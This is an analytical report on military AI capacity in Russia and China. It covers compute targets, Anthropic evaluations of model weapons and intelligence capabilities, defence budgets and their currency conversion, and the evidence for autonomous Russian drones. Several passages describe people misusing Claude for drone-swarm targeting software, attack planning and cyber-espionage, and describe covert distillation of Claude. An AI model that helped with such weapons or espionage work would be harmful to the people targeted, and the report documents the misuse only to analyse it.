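Russia's national AI strategy aims to raise the country's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflop to 1 exaflop (1,000 petaflops) by 2030. The number of chips this represents depends on which arithmetic the target refers to. An H100 chip performs about 1 petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so the target would equal about 1,000 chips. In the 64-bit arithmetic used for scientific supercomputing, the same chip performs only about 0.067 petaflop, and the target would equal about 15,000 chips.

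The strategy's starting figure of 0.073 exaflop probably comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. In 2022 the TOP500 listed seven Russian machines with a combined score of about 0.074 exaflop. If the figure does come from that list, it refers to 64-bit arithmetic, and the larger number of chips is the right one.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to 81,000 H100 chips. Epoch puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

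| Compared with | Size in H100-equivalents | Russia's target if 16-bit (1,000 chips) | Russia's target if 64-bit (15,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger | 81,000 | 1.2% | 19% |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | under 0.1% | 1.3% |
| World total, Stanford HAI | 17.1 million | under 0.01% | 0.09% |

Even on the more generous reading, Russia's 2030 target for the whole country is less than a fifth of the computing power of one Chinese data centre already in operation. The target will compare even less favourably by then, because the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Russia may have more computing power than the target suggests, because the TOP500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, and companies that import banned chips have good reason not to submit them.

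At least one Russian company advertises a server built on Nvidia H200s, which the United States bans from export to Russia. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes the server, which holds up to 20 H200s and which Delta Computers presented in December 2025 as Russia's "most powerful AI platform". Fifty such servers would meet the 16-bit version of the target, and 750 would meet the 64-bit version. The company's founder admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". Russia's own chip industry hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology from 2011, by 2030, so Russia has no domestic supplier equivalent to Huawei.

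Sokolov reports that a centre at HSE University that monitors AI for the Russian government estimates Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, which produces text and images. The estimate does not cover machine vision, which matters more for drones.

### How far the best Chinese models trail

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but its lead in models is much smaller. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as on par with a group of wealthy democracies in AI models, but rates the democracies as dominant in chips and cloud computing. *US vs China*, a website using Stanford HAI data, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. That figure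 comes from Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Such votes may miss differences that appear only in long or specialised work.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested AI models on work closer to what armed forces and intelligence services do. It compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with several Claude models. These included Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use, and the weaker Sonnet 5.

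| Test | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error in locating a photograph | 37 km | 385 km | 384 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 16.7% | 9.9% |
| Median error in locating a person's home from a week of posts | 20.1 km | 26.4 km | 31.3 km |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. In locating photographs, K3's typical error is ten times that of Mythos Preview, but it places two-thirds as many within a kilometre of the correct spot. In another test, models had to match invented social media accounts that belonged to the same person. K3 nearly matched the best Claude models on easy and medium cases but fell behind when the account holders were more careful.

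K3 performs about as well as Sonnet 5, an American model tested at the same time, which suggests that the best Chinese models trail by months rather than years. The evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate because the lag differs from task to task. Anthropic designed the tests and argues in the same document for protecting the democracies' lead in chips, so it has an interest in the results. However, it also published poor scores for one of its own products.

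Two countries with models of similar quality can still differ greatly in how much they can use them, because every answer takes computing time. A country with a seventh of the other's chips must run fewer copies of its model or run them more slowly.

### Borrowed models and what they cost

Countries with little computing power can adapt an existing open-weight model by training it a little further on their own material, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original. Russian developers adapt the American Llama, the French Mistral, and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Alibaba cannot take back a copy of Qwen that a Russian laboratory has already downloaded, but the laboratory has no control over when or whether Alibaba will publish the next version.

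Closed models are often stronger, but their owners can cut users off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons or related intelligence and procurement. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A small Russian freelance team was writing software for a swarm of attack drones that would choose their own targets. It had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. The team said Russia's defence ministry funded it, but Anthropic could not verify this.

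One user in China built software for planning attacks on air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked this user to research institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Another user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic banned the accounts, and does not describe any of these weapons as in service. These projects are at the beginning of the four stages from announcement to sustained use.

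The cases suggest that some Chinese and Russian developers find American models worth the trouble even though good Chinese ones are available. They cannot show how common this is, because Anthropic sees only its own users. The Chinese developer of the air-defence software also ran a model on an internal network, and that model would have kept working after the ban.

Chinese AI companies borrow on a much larger scale through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories did this with Claude without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. This copying helps explain how Chinese models stay close to stronger ones with so much less compute. But developers can distill only models they can query, and Anthropic saw no attempts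 against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

The copying also makes Chinese models harder to assess. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Some customers impressed by Kimi or DeepSeek may therefore have been judging an American product.

One such customer was an IT operator working with data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry. DeepSeek forwarded the operator's requests, which included working passwords for a government database, to an American company. A country that depends on foreign AI services can expose its secrets as well as lose access to the services. It can avoid these risks by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but then it needs chips.

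### Where a lag at the frontier matters

Anthropic also tested how well models could write terminal guidance software for a small simulated drone attacking a vehicle. In each trial, a model had twelve launches and could revise its software after every one. Each model completed five trials at each of nine difficulty levels, for a total of 540 launches.

| Model | Hits over 540 launches | Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car |
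|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% | 80% |
| Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% |

The best American models are clearly ahead of K3 here. But the difference between K3 and Sonnet 5 is about nine hits against four, which is too few to rank them. The launches within a trial also share much of the same software, so the 540 launches provide less evidence than 540 independent launches would. No model consistently handled vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys.

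Simulation also limits the results. The simulated camera image was simpler than a real one, which made some of the work easier, but vehicles could blend into the background more than they usually do in reality. Real drones can carry better cameras and separate tracking hardware. The models had no internet access, ready-made software or human engineer, so Anthropic treats the scores as "a floor rather than a ceiling". Only flights with real hardware could show whether any of the software would work in combat.

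The scores are also a poor guide to what Russian or Chinese drones can do, because they measure how far a language model can replace an engineer, and both countries have engineers. For example, Russia mass-produces drones with terminal guidance, even though K3 almost always failed at that task on its own.

The model on the drone is also very different from Claude or Kimi. It finds a vehicle or follows a shape in camera images. Such models typically have a few million to tens of millions of parameters, compared with a trillion in Meituan's model. They run on a small battery-powered computer, such as the Nvidia module in Russia's V2U drone, and a developer can train one on a single server. The Russian freelance team rented one machine to do this. Even 1,000 H100s, the smaller version of Russia's 2030 target, would be more than enough to retrain such models regularly.

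More domestic computing power does little for a drone in flight. To use a large model in a distant data centre, the drone would need a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Onboard software is usually limited less by computing power than by the supply of good combat footage, cheap electronics and people who can update the program quickly. A strong frontier model can still help by speeding up the programming.

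Intelligence analysis depends much more on large models, because the software must read long documents and connect facts scattered across them. In the test with invented social media accounts, a typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview completed its full assessment in about 11 minutes. To do this for thousands of people, an intelligence service needs a good model and many chips to run it.

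Cyber operations also involve many steps that a capable model can carry out by itself. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group, which it links to the espionage group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, using Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, so Russian drones can benefit indirectly from a frontier model when hackers use it to steal technology.

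The evidence is weakest for planning, because none of Anthropic's tests measured it. Planning requires a model to weigh many reports and work out the consequences of a decision over several steps, skills that small onboard models lack. The Russian military rates its own AI for text far below its AI for images, so the lag probably hurts it more at headquarters than at the front. China can run models close to the frontier on its own chips, though in smaller numbers than the United States.

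## How much does each country spend on military research?

In its 2025 budget request, the Pentagon asked Congress for about $143 billion for defence R&D, which covers military research, development and testing but not purchases of finished equipment. The 27 EU countries together spent about a seventh of that amount. China and Russia don't publish their totals, though outsiders have estimated part of China's.

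### Published, estimated and secret figures

The totals below for the United States, China and Russia come from SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) adds up what EU defence ministries report. The table's estimate of Chinese R&D comes from *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) and covers only research that China pays for outside its official defence budget.

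| | Total military spending, 2025 | Defence R&D | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954bn (SIPRI) | $143bn (Pentagon request for 2025) | Published |
| EU | €418bn, about $486bn (European Defence Agency) | €17bn, about $20bn, in 2025 (European Defence Agency) | Published, with some national figures estimated |
| China | $336bn (SIPRI) | $35bn in 2024, outside the official budget only (Fravel and colleagues) | Both estimated; R&D inside the official budget is secret |
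| Russia | $190bn (SIPRI) | n/a | Total estimated; R&D secret |

These totals can change for reasons unrelated to a country's own forces. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and American spending fell by 7.5 percent in 2025 mainly because Congress approved no new Pentagon money for Ukraine.

The EU spends 4 percent of its defence budget on R&D, compared with roughly 15 percent for the United States. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because some EU countries record the development of major weapons as equipment purchases. A few member states do most of the EU's research.

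The United Nations asks every member to report its military spending each year, on a standard form that has one line for research and another for development and testing. The UN's *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists the 62 governments that had replied by July 2025. The United States, China and Russia were not among them. China has since reported its 2024 spending, according to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, but its figures are usually split only into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment.

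Outsiders have to infer China's military research spending from civilian statistics. SIPRI takes the total that China announces for research, subtracts what China reports for specific programmes, and treats the remainder as secret military work. Fravel and colleagues instead add up spending by defence industries and national technology programmes. SIPRI's estimate equals about 14 percent of the official defence budget, and Fravel and colleagues' estimate equals 15 percent. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates are not fully independent because Fravel and colleagues checked their figure against SIPRI's.

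Outsiders cannot separate Russia's spending on research from its spending on ammunition, because most of the "National Defence" chapter of its budget is classified. The classified share was about 79 percent in 2025, up from 73 percent in 2024.

### Why AI budgets can't be compared

The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Much of the difference is because the 2026 figure covers whole drones and uncrewed boats as well as the software that runs them.

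The European Defence Agency gives no separate figure for AI. The EU's joint research fund offered just over €1 billion in 2025 across all fields of defence technology: €460 million for research and €605 million for developing new capabilities. EU countries also use civilian programmes such as Horizon Europe to pay for AI with military uses. China and Russia publish no AI total. The PLA tenders that Probasco and colleagues collected show individual purchases and cannot be added up into a budget.

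Even a complete AI budget would be a poor guide to capability. The computer that gives a Molniya drone its terminal guidance is cheap, and an accountant would probably record it as part of the drone. Most of a large spending total can also go to things other than AI. In 2025 the United States allocated $23.8 billion to two submarine programmes, more than the EU's entire defence R&D spending.

### How to convert a budget into dollars

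China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.9096 trillion yuan, up 7 percent, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). The increase is larger in CSIS's dollar figures, at 13 percent (from $244.8 billion to $276.7 billion), because CSIS converted the newer budget at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar and the older one at about 7.3.

Market exchange rates also don't reflect differences in prices. A Chinese soldier's meals, uniform and wages cost less than an American's, so the same sum pays for more soldiers in China. Purchasing power parity instead compares budgets by what they buy at home. The World Bank surveys prices in many countries and calculates how many yuan buy what one dollar buys in America. Dividing a sum in yuan by that ratio gives its dollar equivalent, so a lower ratio produces a higher total.

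The purchasing power ratio between the yuan and the dollar varies widely by type of spending. In the World Bank's 2021 survey it was 3.99 yuan per dollar for the whole Chinese economy, 1.93 for construction and 9.92 for machinery and equipment. The market rate that Fravel and colleagues use for 2024 was 7.20. At that rate, construction costs much less in China than in the United States, but machinery costs more.

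Fravel and colleagues apply a separate ratio to each part of China's official 2024 budget of 1,670 billion yuan. China had not published a breakdown for that year, so they use the shares it reported to the United Nations in 2020.

- **Pay and personnel** (29.6 percent). A Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month and an American one about $2,730, which gives a ratio of 2.70. Personnel costs also include food and clothing, so the researchers average this with the World Bank's ratio for consumer goods, 3.90, to get 3.30.
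- **Operations and training** (33.2 percent). Fuel has a world price, ammunition is mostly domestic, and repairs and shelter resemble consumer spending. The average of 7.20, 3.99 and 3.90 is 5.03.
- **Equipment** (37.2 percent). The researchers use the World Bank's machinery ratio, 9.92.

| Part of the budget | Billion yuan | At the market rate | Ratio | With separate ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
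| Personnel | 494.3 | $68.7bn | 3.30 | $149.8bn |
| Operations and training | 554.4 | $77.0bn | 5.03 | $110.2bn |
| Equipment | 621.2 | $86.3bn | 9.92 | $62.6bn |
| Total | 1,670 | $232bn | | $323bn |

The total rises by 39 percent. Spending on personnel more than doubles, while spending on equipment falls by more than a quarter. The result also depends on how China divides its budget. According to CSIS, China later reported that 42.4 percent of its 2024 spending went to equipment. If the rest is split in the same proportions as before, the total falls to about $310 billion.

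Spending on advanced chips and imported parts should not be converted at the economy-wide ratio, because low Chinese wages do not make them cheaper. If the PLA buys a foreign component for $10,000, it pays 72,000 yuan at the market rate. Dividing that by the economy-wide ratio of 3.99 gives about $18,000, as if the PLA had received almost two components. A smuggler's markup makes the error worse, because the extra yuan paid for the same part are counted as extra military strength. The same error affects estimates for Chinese weapons with many foreign components and for AI servers built on Nvidia chips.

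The machinery ratio probably leads to an underestimate for some weapons. China mass-produces small drones and ships more cheaply than most countries, and a ratio based on machinery in general may not reflect that advantage. Fravel and colleagues accept that one could divide equipment into simpler and more advanced items. Applying the economy-wide ratio to half of the equipment budget raises the total from $323 billion to $369 billion.

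### Does China really spend $700 billion?

Almost everyone who studies China's defence budget agrees that the official figure is too low. It leaves out items such as the People's Armed Police, some military research and part of the space programme. They disagree about how much to add and how to convert the result into dollars.

The $700 billion figure entered American debate in September 2023, when Senator Dan Sullivan said that China's defence spending was "probably close to about $700 billion". James Stavridis, a retired American admiral, attributed the figure to US intelligence, so outsiders cannot check how analysts reached it. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, had told Congress that the Russian and Chinese defence budgets together exceeded the American one if everything was counted.

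Published high estimates usually start with the official budget, add military spending recorded elsewhere and adjust the total for purchasing power. The economist Peter Robertson made an influential case for a large adjustment. In 2019 he calculated that only 1.2 yuan buys as much military labour in China as a dollar buys in the United States, using wages as a share of the economy and an adjustment for education and skills. In 2020 Federico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, concluded that China spent 87 percent as much on its military as the United States.

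Beaver (2025), also at Heritage, argues in *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* that ties between state and private companies hide investment in the arms industry. His *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* (2024) called for the US government to train economists to study China's budget, as it once did for the Soviet one.

*Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) objects to the high estimates partly because they add items on the Chinese side without adding the American equivalents. Bartels, for example, subtracted R&D from the Pentagon's budget but compared the result with a Chinese total that included extra military research. A 2023 bill in Congress would have counted Chinese civilian technology with military uses but not its American counterpart.

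Their second objection is about prices. Robertson's labour ratio is less than half the 2.70 that actual military wages imply. Some studies apply the economy-wide ratio to everything except pay, including fighter aircraft and submarines. The next table shows how much the choice of ratio changes the estimate, using the same official budget of 1,670 billion yuan.

| Conversion | Dollar equivalent |
|---|---|
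| Market rate for everything | $232bn |
| Separate ratios, as Fravel and colleagues calculate them | $323bn |
| The same, with half of equipment at the economy-wide ratio | $369bn |
| Economy-wide ratio (3.99) for everything | $419bn |
| Robertson's 1.2 for personnel, economy-wide ratio for the rest | $707bn |

The last row comes to about $700 billion without including any hidden spending. More than half of that, $412 billion, comes from personnel costs. This doesn't prove that US intelligence used this method, but it shows how much the choice of ratio can change the estimate.

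When Fravel and colleagues add spending outside the official budget, they get $333 billion at the market rate and $474 billion with separate ratios. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) put China's total for 2024 at $304 billion to $377 billion, 32 to 63 percent above the official figure. In 2002 the Pentagon thought the true total might be as much as four times the official one. The main estimates in yuan are now fairly close, so most of the disagreement about the $700 billion figure is over prices.

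Fravel and colleagues add veterans' benefits and homeland security to the Pentagon's budget, for an American total of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. China's spending is 36 to 38 percent of that. This comparison may make China look a little too weak, because $369 billion of the American total is for veterans, and medical care for former soldiers adds little to present military strength. Without veterans' spending on either side, China's share rises to between 41 and 46 percent. Both totals omit nuclear warhead materials, intelligence and much of the two countries' space programmes.

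The number of weapons China has also makes a $700 billion budget hard to believe. Fravel and colleagues point out that China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than that much money should have bought. China could be spending more on things that are harder to count, such as software, but it would have to hide hundreds of billions of dollars a year there for the total to reach $700 billion.

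The choice of ratio also affects the estimate of Chinese military research. Fravel and colleagues convert it at the market rate because China's best scientists earn close to international salaries and use expensive equipment. But many ordinary engineers earn much less. At the economy-wide ratio, the estimate rises from $35 billion to $63 billion, still less than half of what the Pentagon requested for R&D. Counting the unknown amount of research inside China's official budget would narrow that gap.

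### Can Russia keep paying for the war?

Estimates of Russia's military spending vary less in roubles than after conversion to dollars. In *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, a study for SIPRI, Cooper (2026) adds up military spending across the federal budget and gets about 16 trillion roubles for 2025, or 7.5 percent of GDP. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London puts the total at $186 billion, close to SIPRI's $190 billion.

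The European Defence Agency gives a lower figure for Russian defence spending of €132 billion at market rates, about a third of EU spending. Adjusting for purchasing power raises this to €282 billion, about two-thirds of EU spending. The agency applies one ratio to the whole Russian budget and thinks a defence-specific ratio would probably give an even higher result. That is plausible for pay and for shells made in Russian factories, but doubtful for electronics, because sanctions have forced Russia to buy foreign parts through other countries, where new suppliers charge more, according to SIPRI.

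Inflation also makes growth in roubles misleading. Russian prices rose by about 9.5 percent in 2024, so an arms factory whose costs rose with the average needed that much more money to produce the same amount. After adjusting for prices, Cooper finds that military spending grew by 38 percent in 2024 but by only 6.1 percent in 2025. The war adds to inflation by drawing workers and materials into weapons production, as Andrei Kostin, the head of Russia's second-largest bank, said publicly in 2025.

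Some of the cost never appears as military spending. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, lists regional programmes, state-backed loans to arms manufacturers, treasury advances and purchases by state corporations. A loan lets a factory produce shells without an immediate charge to the defence budget. If the factory cannot repay it, the bank or the state takes the loss later.

The Russian government planned to cut military spending to 14.9 trillion roubles in 2026. OSW, a Polish research centre, says this was the first cut announced since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that the budget relied on optimistic assumptions about oil prices and tax revenue. Novaya Gazeta Europe cited a source close to the budget process who warned that actual military spending often exceeds the plan.

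Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin’s budget plans*, found that Russia spent 10.7 trillion roubles on its military in the first half of 2026, 30 percent more than a year earlier. At that pace, the total for 2026 would exceed 9 percent of the economy, a record for post-Soviet Russia. A projection from six months is uncertain because the state can pay for some orders early, but a cut in military spending for the whole year looks very unlikely.

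The plans for later years look just as doubtful. Кодряну writes in *War is more expensive than the economy* that the government intended to hold military spending near 15 trillion roubles a year, which would include 2027. Kluge expected cuts in the 2027 budget to fall mainly on civilian spending.

Russia can still raise the money, but doing so is becoming more expensive. By the end of July 2026, the budget deficit had reached 2.8 percent of GDP, almost double the target for the full year. The liquid part of the national wealth fund, which had covered earlier deficits, was down to 1.6 percent of GDP. The government therefore has to borrow more at home, and in July it paid almost 17 percent on long-term bonds. Interest payments and subsidised loans had already grown from 4 percent of federal spending in 2022 to 14 percent in the 2025 budget.

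In February 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies saw "little indication" that Russia had become less able to continue the war for a fifth year. Nor is 9 percent of the economy a natural ceiling for defence spending, since Ukraine spends about 40 percent, though with a great deal of foreign help. Long-term research is more likely to suffer than the current war effort. The European Defence Agency reports that a large share of Russian spending replaces losses instead of building new capabilities. Cheap drones suit such a budget, and SIPRI finds that Russia has moved towards buying simpler weapons in large numbers. New sensors or a domestic chip industry would need years of investment before they were useful at the front.

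### What money does not measure

A budget covers one year, but armed forces fight with equipment built up over decades. American spending has stayed high since 2008, while EU countries cut theirs until 2014 and are now filling the gaps those cuts left. Russia entered the war with large stocks of Soviet tanks and artillery that were not paid for out of recent budgets. Old stocks are less useful in AI, because recognition software soon goes out of date.

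Two countries can also get very different results from spending the same amount. In the EU, only about 11 percent of equipment spending goes to joint purchases with other European countries, so governments often pay separately to develop and maintain similar weapons. The Pentagon reports that China's state-owned arms companies face little competition and have little reason to cut costs. Corruption also wastes money, which spending totals don't show. SIPRI found no new constraint on Chinese military spending in 2025, even as an anti-corruption campaign removed senior military and arms industry officials.

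Countries can take years to turn military funding into equipment. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States allocated $127 billion to the Pentagon for support related to Ukraine, but had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. EU countries increased their spending on equipment and R&D by 75 percent after inflation between 2023 and 2025, while their military personnel grew by 3.8 percent. Those countries still have to recruit the crews and technicians that many of the new weapons will need.

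## What has Russia used in combat?

Russian forces routinely use drones with software that steers them through the last stretch of an attack, and command software that links drone pilots to artillery. They have probably also used autonomous weapons, though it is unclear how many. A Russian company has advertised drone swarms since 2021, but they have no confirmed use in combat. The table places the main systems on the scale from announced to sustained.

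| System | What the software is meant to do | Who picks the target | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronshtadt's Grom swarm | Coordinate up to ten small drones | An operator | Announced |
| Lancet | Refine the final approach | An operator | Sustained as a weapon; one operator's account of its AI in combat |
| Molniya, standard versions | Follow a marked shape if the radio link fails | An operator | Sustained |
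| Molniya, self-targeting version | Choose an object near a programmed destination | Probably the software | Used in combat |
| V2U | Navigate, find a target and attack it | Probably the software, since autumn 2025 | Used in combat |
| Shahed-type drone with an Nvidia computer | Possibly recognise targets and steer onto them | Unclear | Used in combat, but with no proof of what the AI does |
| Glaz/Groza | Turn drone footage into firing data for artillery | People | Sustained |
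| Svod | Give units a shared picture of the battlefield | People | Announced, with field trials planned for autumn 2025 |

### A failed swarm and two working drones

Kronshtadt's swarm got no further than mock-ups and a partnership announcement. The company does have a working drone, the Orion, a large aircraft for reconnaissance and strikes. At the 2021 Dubai Airshow, it presented a new control station for the Orion and said AI would take over part of the operator's work, for example by drawing a three-dimensional picture of the terrain that included objects hard to see in the camera image. The company said Orions in service already had this feature, but Bondar found no public confirmation. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot Orions down, and she saw no sign that the drone can manoeuvre to avoid air defences. She classes it as a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automation.

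Another Kronshtadt product, Mushtra-E, comes closer to what sustained capability requires because it retrains a drone's recognition software on images from the user's own flights. A unit could use it to update the software when the enemy changes its camouflage. Bondar uses Mushtra-E to judge the company's skill in machine vision but doesn't name any unit that has it. By August 2025, Kronshtadt had lost a strategic investor and faced growing debts and lawsuits from subcontractors. A company in that position would struggle to provide years of support for such a system.

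ZALA Aero's Lancet is a proven weapon, but people still make the main decisions. A separate reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station. An operator there chooses one and sends its position and picture to the Lancet, whose software can then refine the final approach. Russian media report that the latest version can hit particular weak points on a vehicle, even in poor visibility. Bondar reasons that this would require a large collection of images of Ukrainian and Western vehicles. Her inference is sound if the reports are accurate, but they are hard for outsiders to check because ZALA discloses few details of its military software.

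The Molniya does much of the same work as the Lancet for far less money. The first version cost about $300, and a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engine Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, which is probably too high for a strike drone, the Molniyas would have cost about half as much in total as the Lancets.

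Launches have since risen steeply. Вакаренко (2026), in *РФ запустила майже 8 тисяч “Молній” і “Ланцетів” за тиждень*, reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Molniya and Lancet launches between 29 October and 4 November 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia fired nearly 8,000 Molniya and Lancet drones at Ukraine’s front*, reports that Russia launched more than 1,600 Molniyas on the busiest day, 30 October. The weekly total averages about 1,135 drones a day, 13 times the daily average for September 2025. The true increase may be smaller, because the earlier figure covers only one version of the Molniya and the two counts come from different sources. Even so, Russia can clearly launch drones with basic terminal guidance in large numbers for months.

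It is harder to establish how much the guidance helps. A Ukrainian electronic warfare unit stopped 50 Molniyas in 19 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian unit downs 696 Russian drones in 19 days without firing shot*. In theory, jamming has little effect once the operator has marked a target, but these drones evidently still needed a signal when the unit jammed them. They may have been on their way, before the operator had a target to mark, or they may have been reconnaissance versions.

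Russia is also using more Molniyas that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, reported the increase on 19 November, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). A cable adds weight and shortens a drone's range, so Bondar considered the Molniya's software the better answer to jamming. Russia's return to cables suggests that its units still prefer to have a human pilot steer the drone all the way to the target for some tasks.

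Russia also keeps changing the Molniya in ways unrelated to AI. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that a heavier version, the Molniya-13, is appearing on more parts of the front. A Ukrainian officer it cites thinks medium-range drones with small warheads can no longer disrupt supply lines as they once did. Sustaining a capability requires this kind of update, in this case mainly a larger warhead.

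### The V2U and the missing radio

The V2U, a small attack drone with an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres, provides the strongest evidence that Russia has used an autonomous weapon repeatedly. Most of that evidence comes from wreckage.

Ukrainian specialists found that the V2U drone carries an Nvidia Jetson computer, which is powerful enough to run recognition software on camera images during flight. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 also had mobile network modems, so an operator could stay in contact with them. The ones intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of external communication. They held their height and course using onboard sensors, without satellite navigation.

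Without a modem, the drone has no signal to jam, but nobody can choose a target, confirm it or call off the attack after launch.

The V2Us of autumn 2025 most likely selected their own targets, given their missing radio and the recognition software reported on board. The software is the stronger evidence. Ukrainian analysts reported a trained network that picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people, and a drone that only flies to fixed coordinates has no use for one. The missing radio and the onboard computer are weaker evidence, because a drone without a radio can also fly to fixed coordinates, as many long-range drones do, and a drone may need a computer just to navigate by camera. Bondar writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

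The evidence from the V2U's behaviour is weaker. In one reported attack in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then attacked together. Bondar reads this as a sign that the drones selected the target themselves and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still carried modems in June and July, so an operator could have directed the attack in May.

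It is also unclear how well the software tells one object from another. Bondar writes that it recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". If so, the drone may detect a vehicle but be unable to tell an army lorry from a bus. That would make it less useful to the Russian army and more dangerous to civilians.

The claim that V2Us coordinate as a swarm is an inference from how they look and fly. Groups of six or seven have flown at staggered heights with distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests that the drones may use their cameras to recognise each other by these markings, which would let the group stay together without radio. If air defences destroy one drone, the others reportedly take evasive action and regroup. But drones launched one after another on the same programmed route would also arrive as a group, and ground crews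 have other reasons to mark aircraft. Bondar cites no recovered code that searches for the markings, which would be much better evidence of coordination.

Bondar writes in the body of her study that the visual coordination "remains inferential and cannot be confirmed with certainty", but her executive summary lists "coordinated group activity using visual markings" as observed behaviour. Anyone who reads only the summary will get a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

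Russia has continued to develop the V2U. A reconnaissance version carries extra batteries in place of the warhead and lands by parachute, and recovered software suggests that Russia has also worked on a delivery version. Repeated use and new versions bring the V2U close to the fourth stage, but Bondar gives no launch total or hit rate, so the third stage is the safer classification.

### The attack of 6 July 2026

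The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was a Molniya. The victims were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer reports that a forensic team examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.

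The investigators' conclusions rest on several findings, and some of their inferences are much safer than others.

| What investigators found or reported | What they inferred |
|---|---|
| Cameras but no antennas, and no radio signals from the group | No pilot was steering the drones |
| Images of the terrain stored on the onboard computer | The drones followed visual landmarks to stay on course |
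| Code for recognising certain objects, such as propane tanks | The software chose the exact object to hit |
| A crash into a wall on the way to a gas station | The drone was probably heading for propane tanks |

The safest conclusion is that no one was piloting the drone, because the missing antennas and the radio silence are independent evidence for it. The conclusion about how it navigated is nearly as certain, provided the Ukrainian account of the stored images is accurate. The conclusion about its choice of target depends on the code, which only Ukrainian officials have described. The inference about the propane tanks is the weakest, since the drone never reached them, but it is plausible because air defence officials say Russia had aimed other test drones at pumps and tanks at gas stations.

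Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because of the Nvidia computers and the missing antennas, and Kramer reports that further investigation confirmed it. Serhii Minaiev, the colonel in charge of air defence in Zaporizhzhia, said that machines were now "making decisions to strike". Bondar made a more careful claim, about testing rather than routine use. She told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

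She also said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. In April she had written that Russia kept deploying the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if those casualties were wounded rather than killed, or if their deaths were not documented. Either way, the July attack is better documented than anything the V2U has done.

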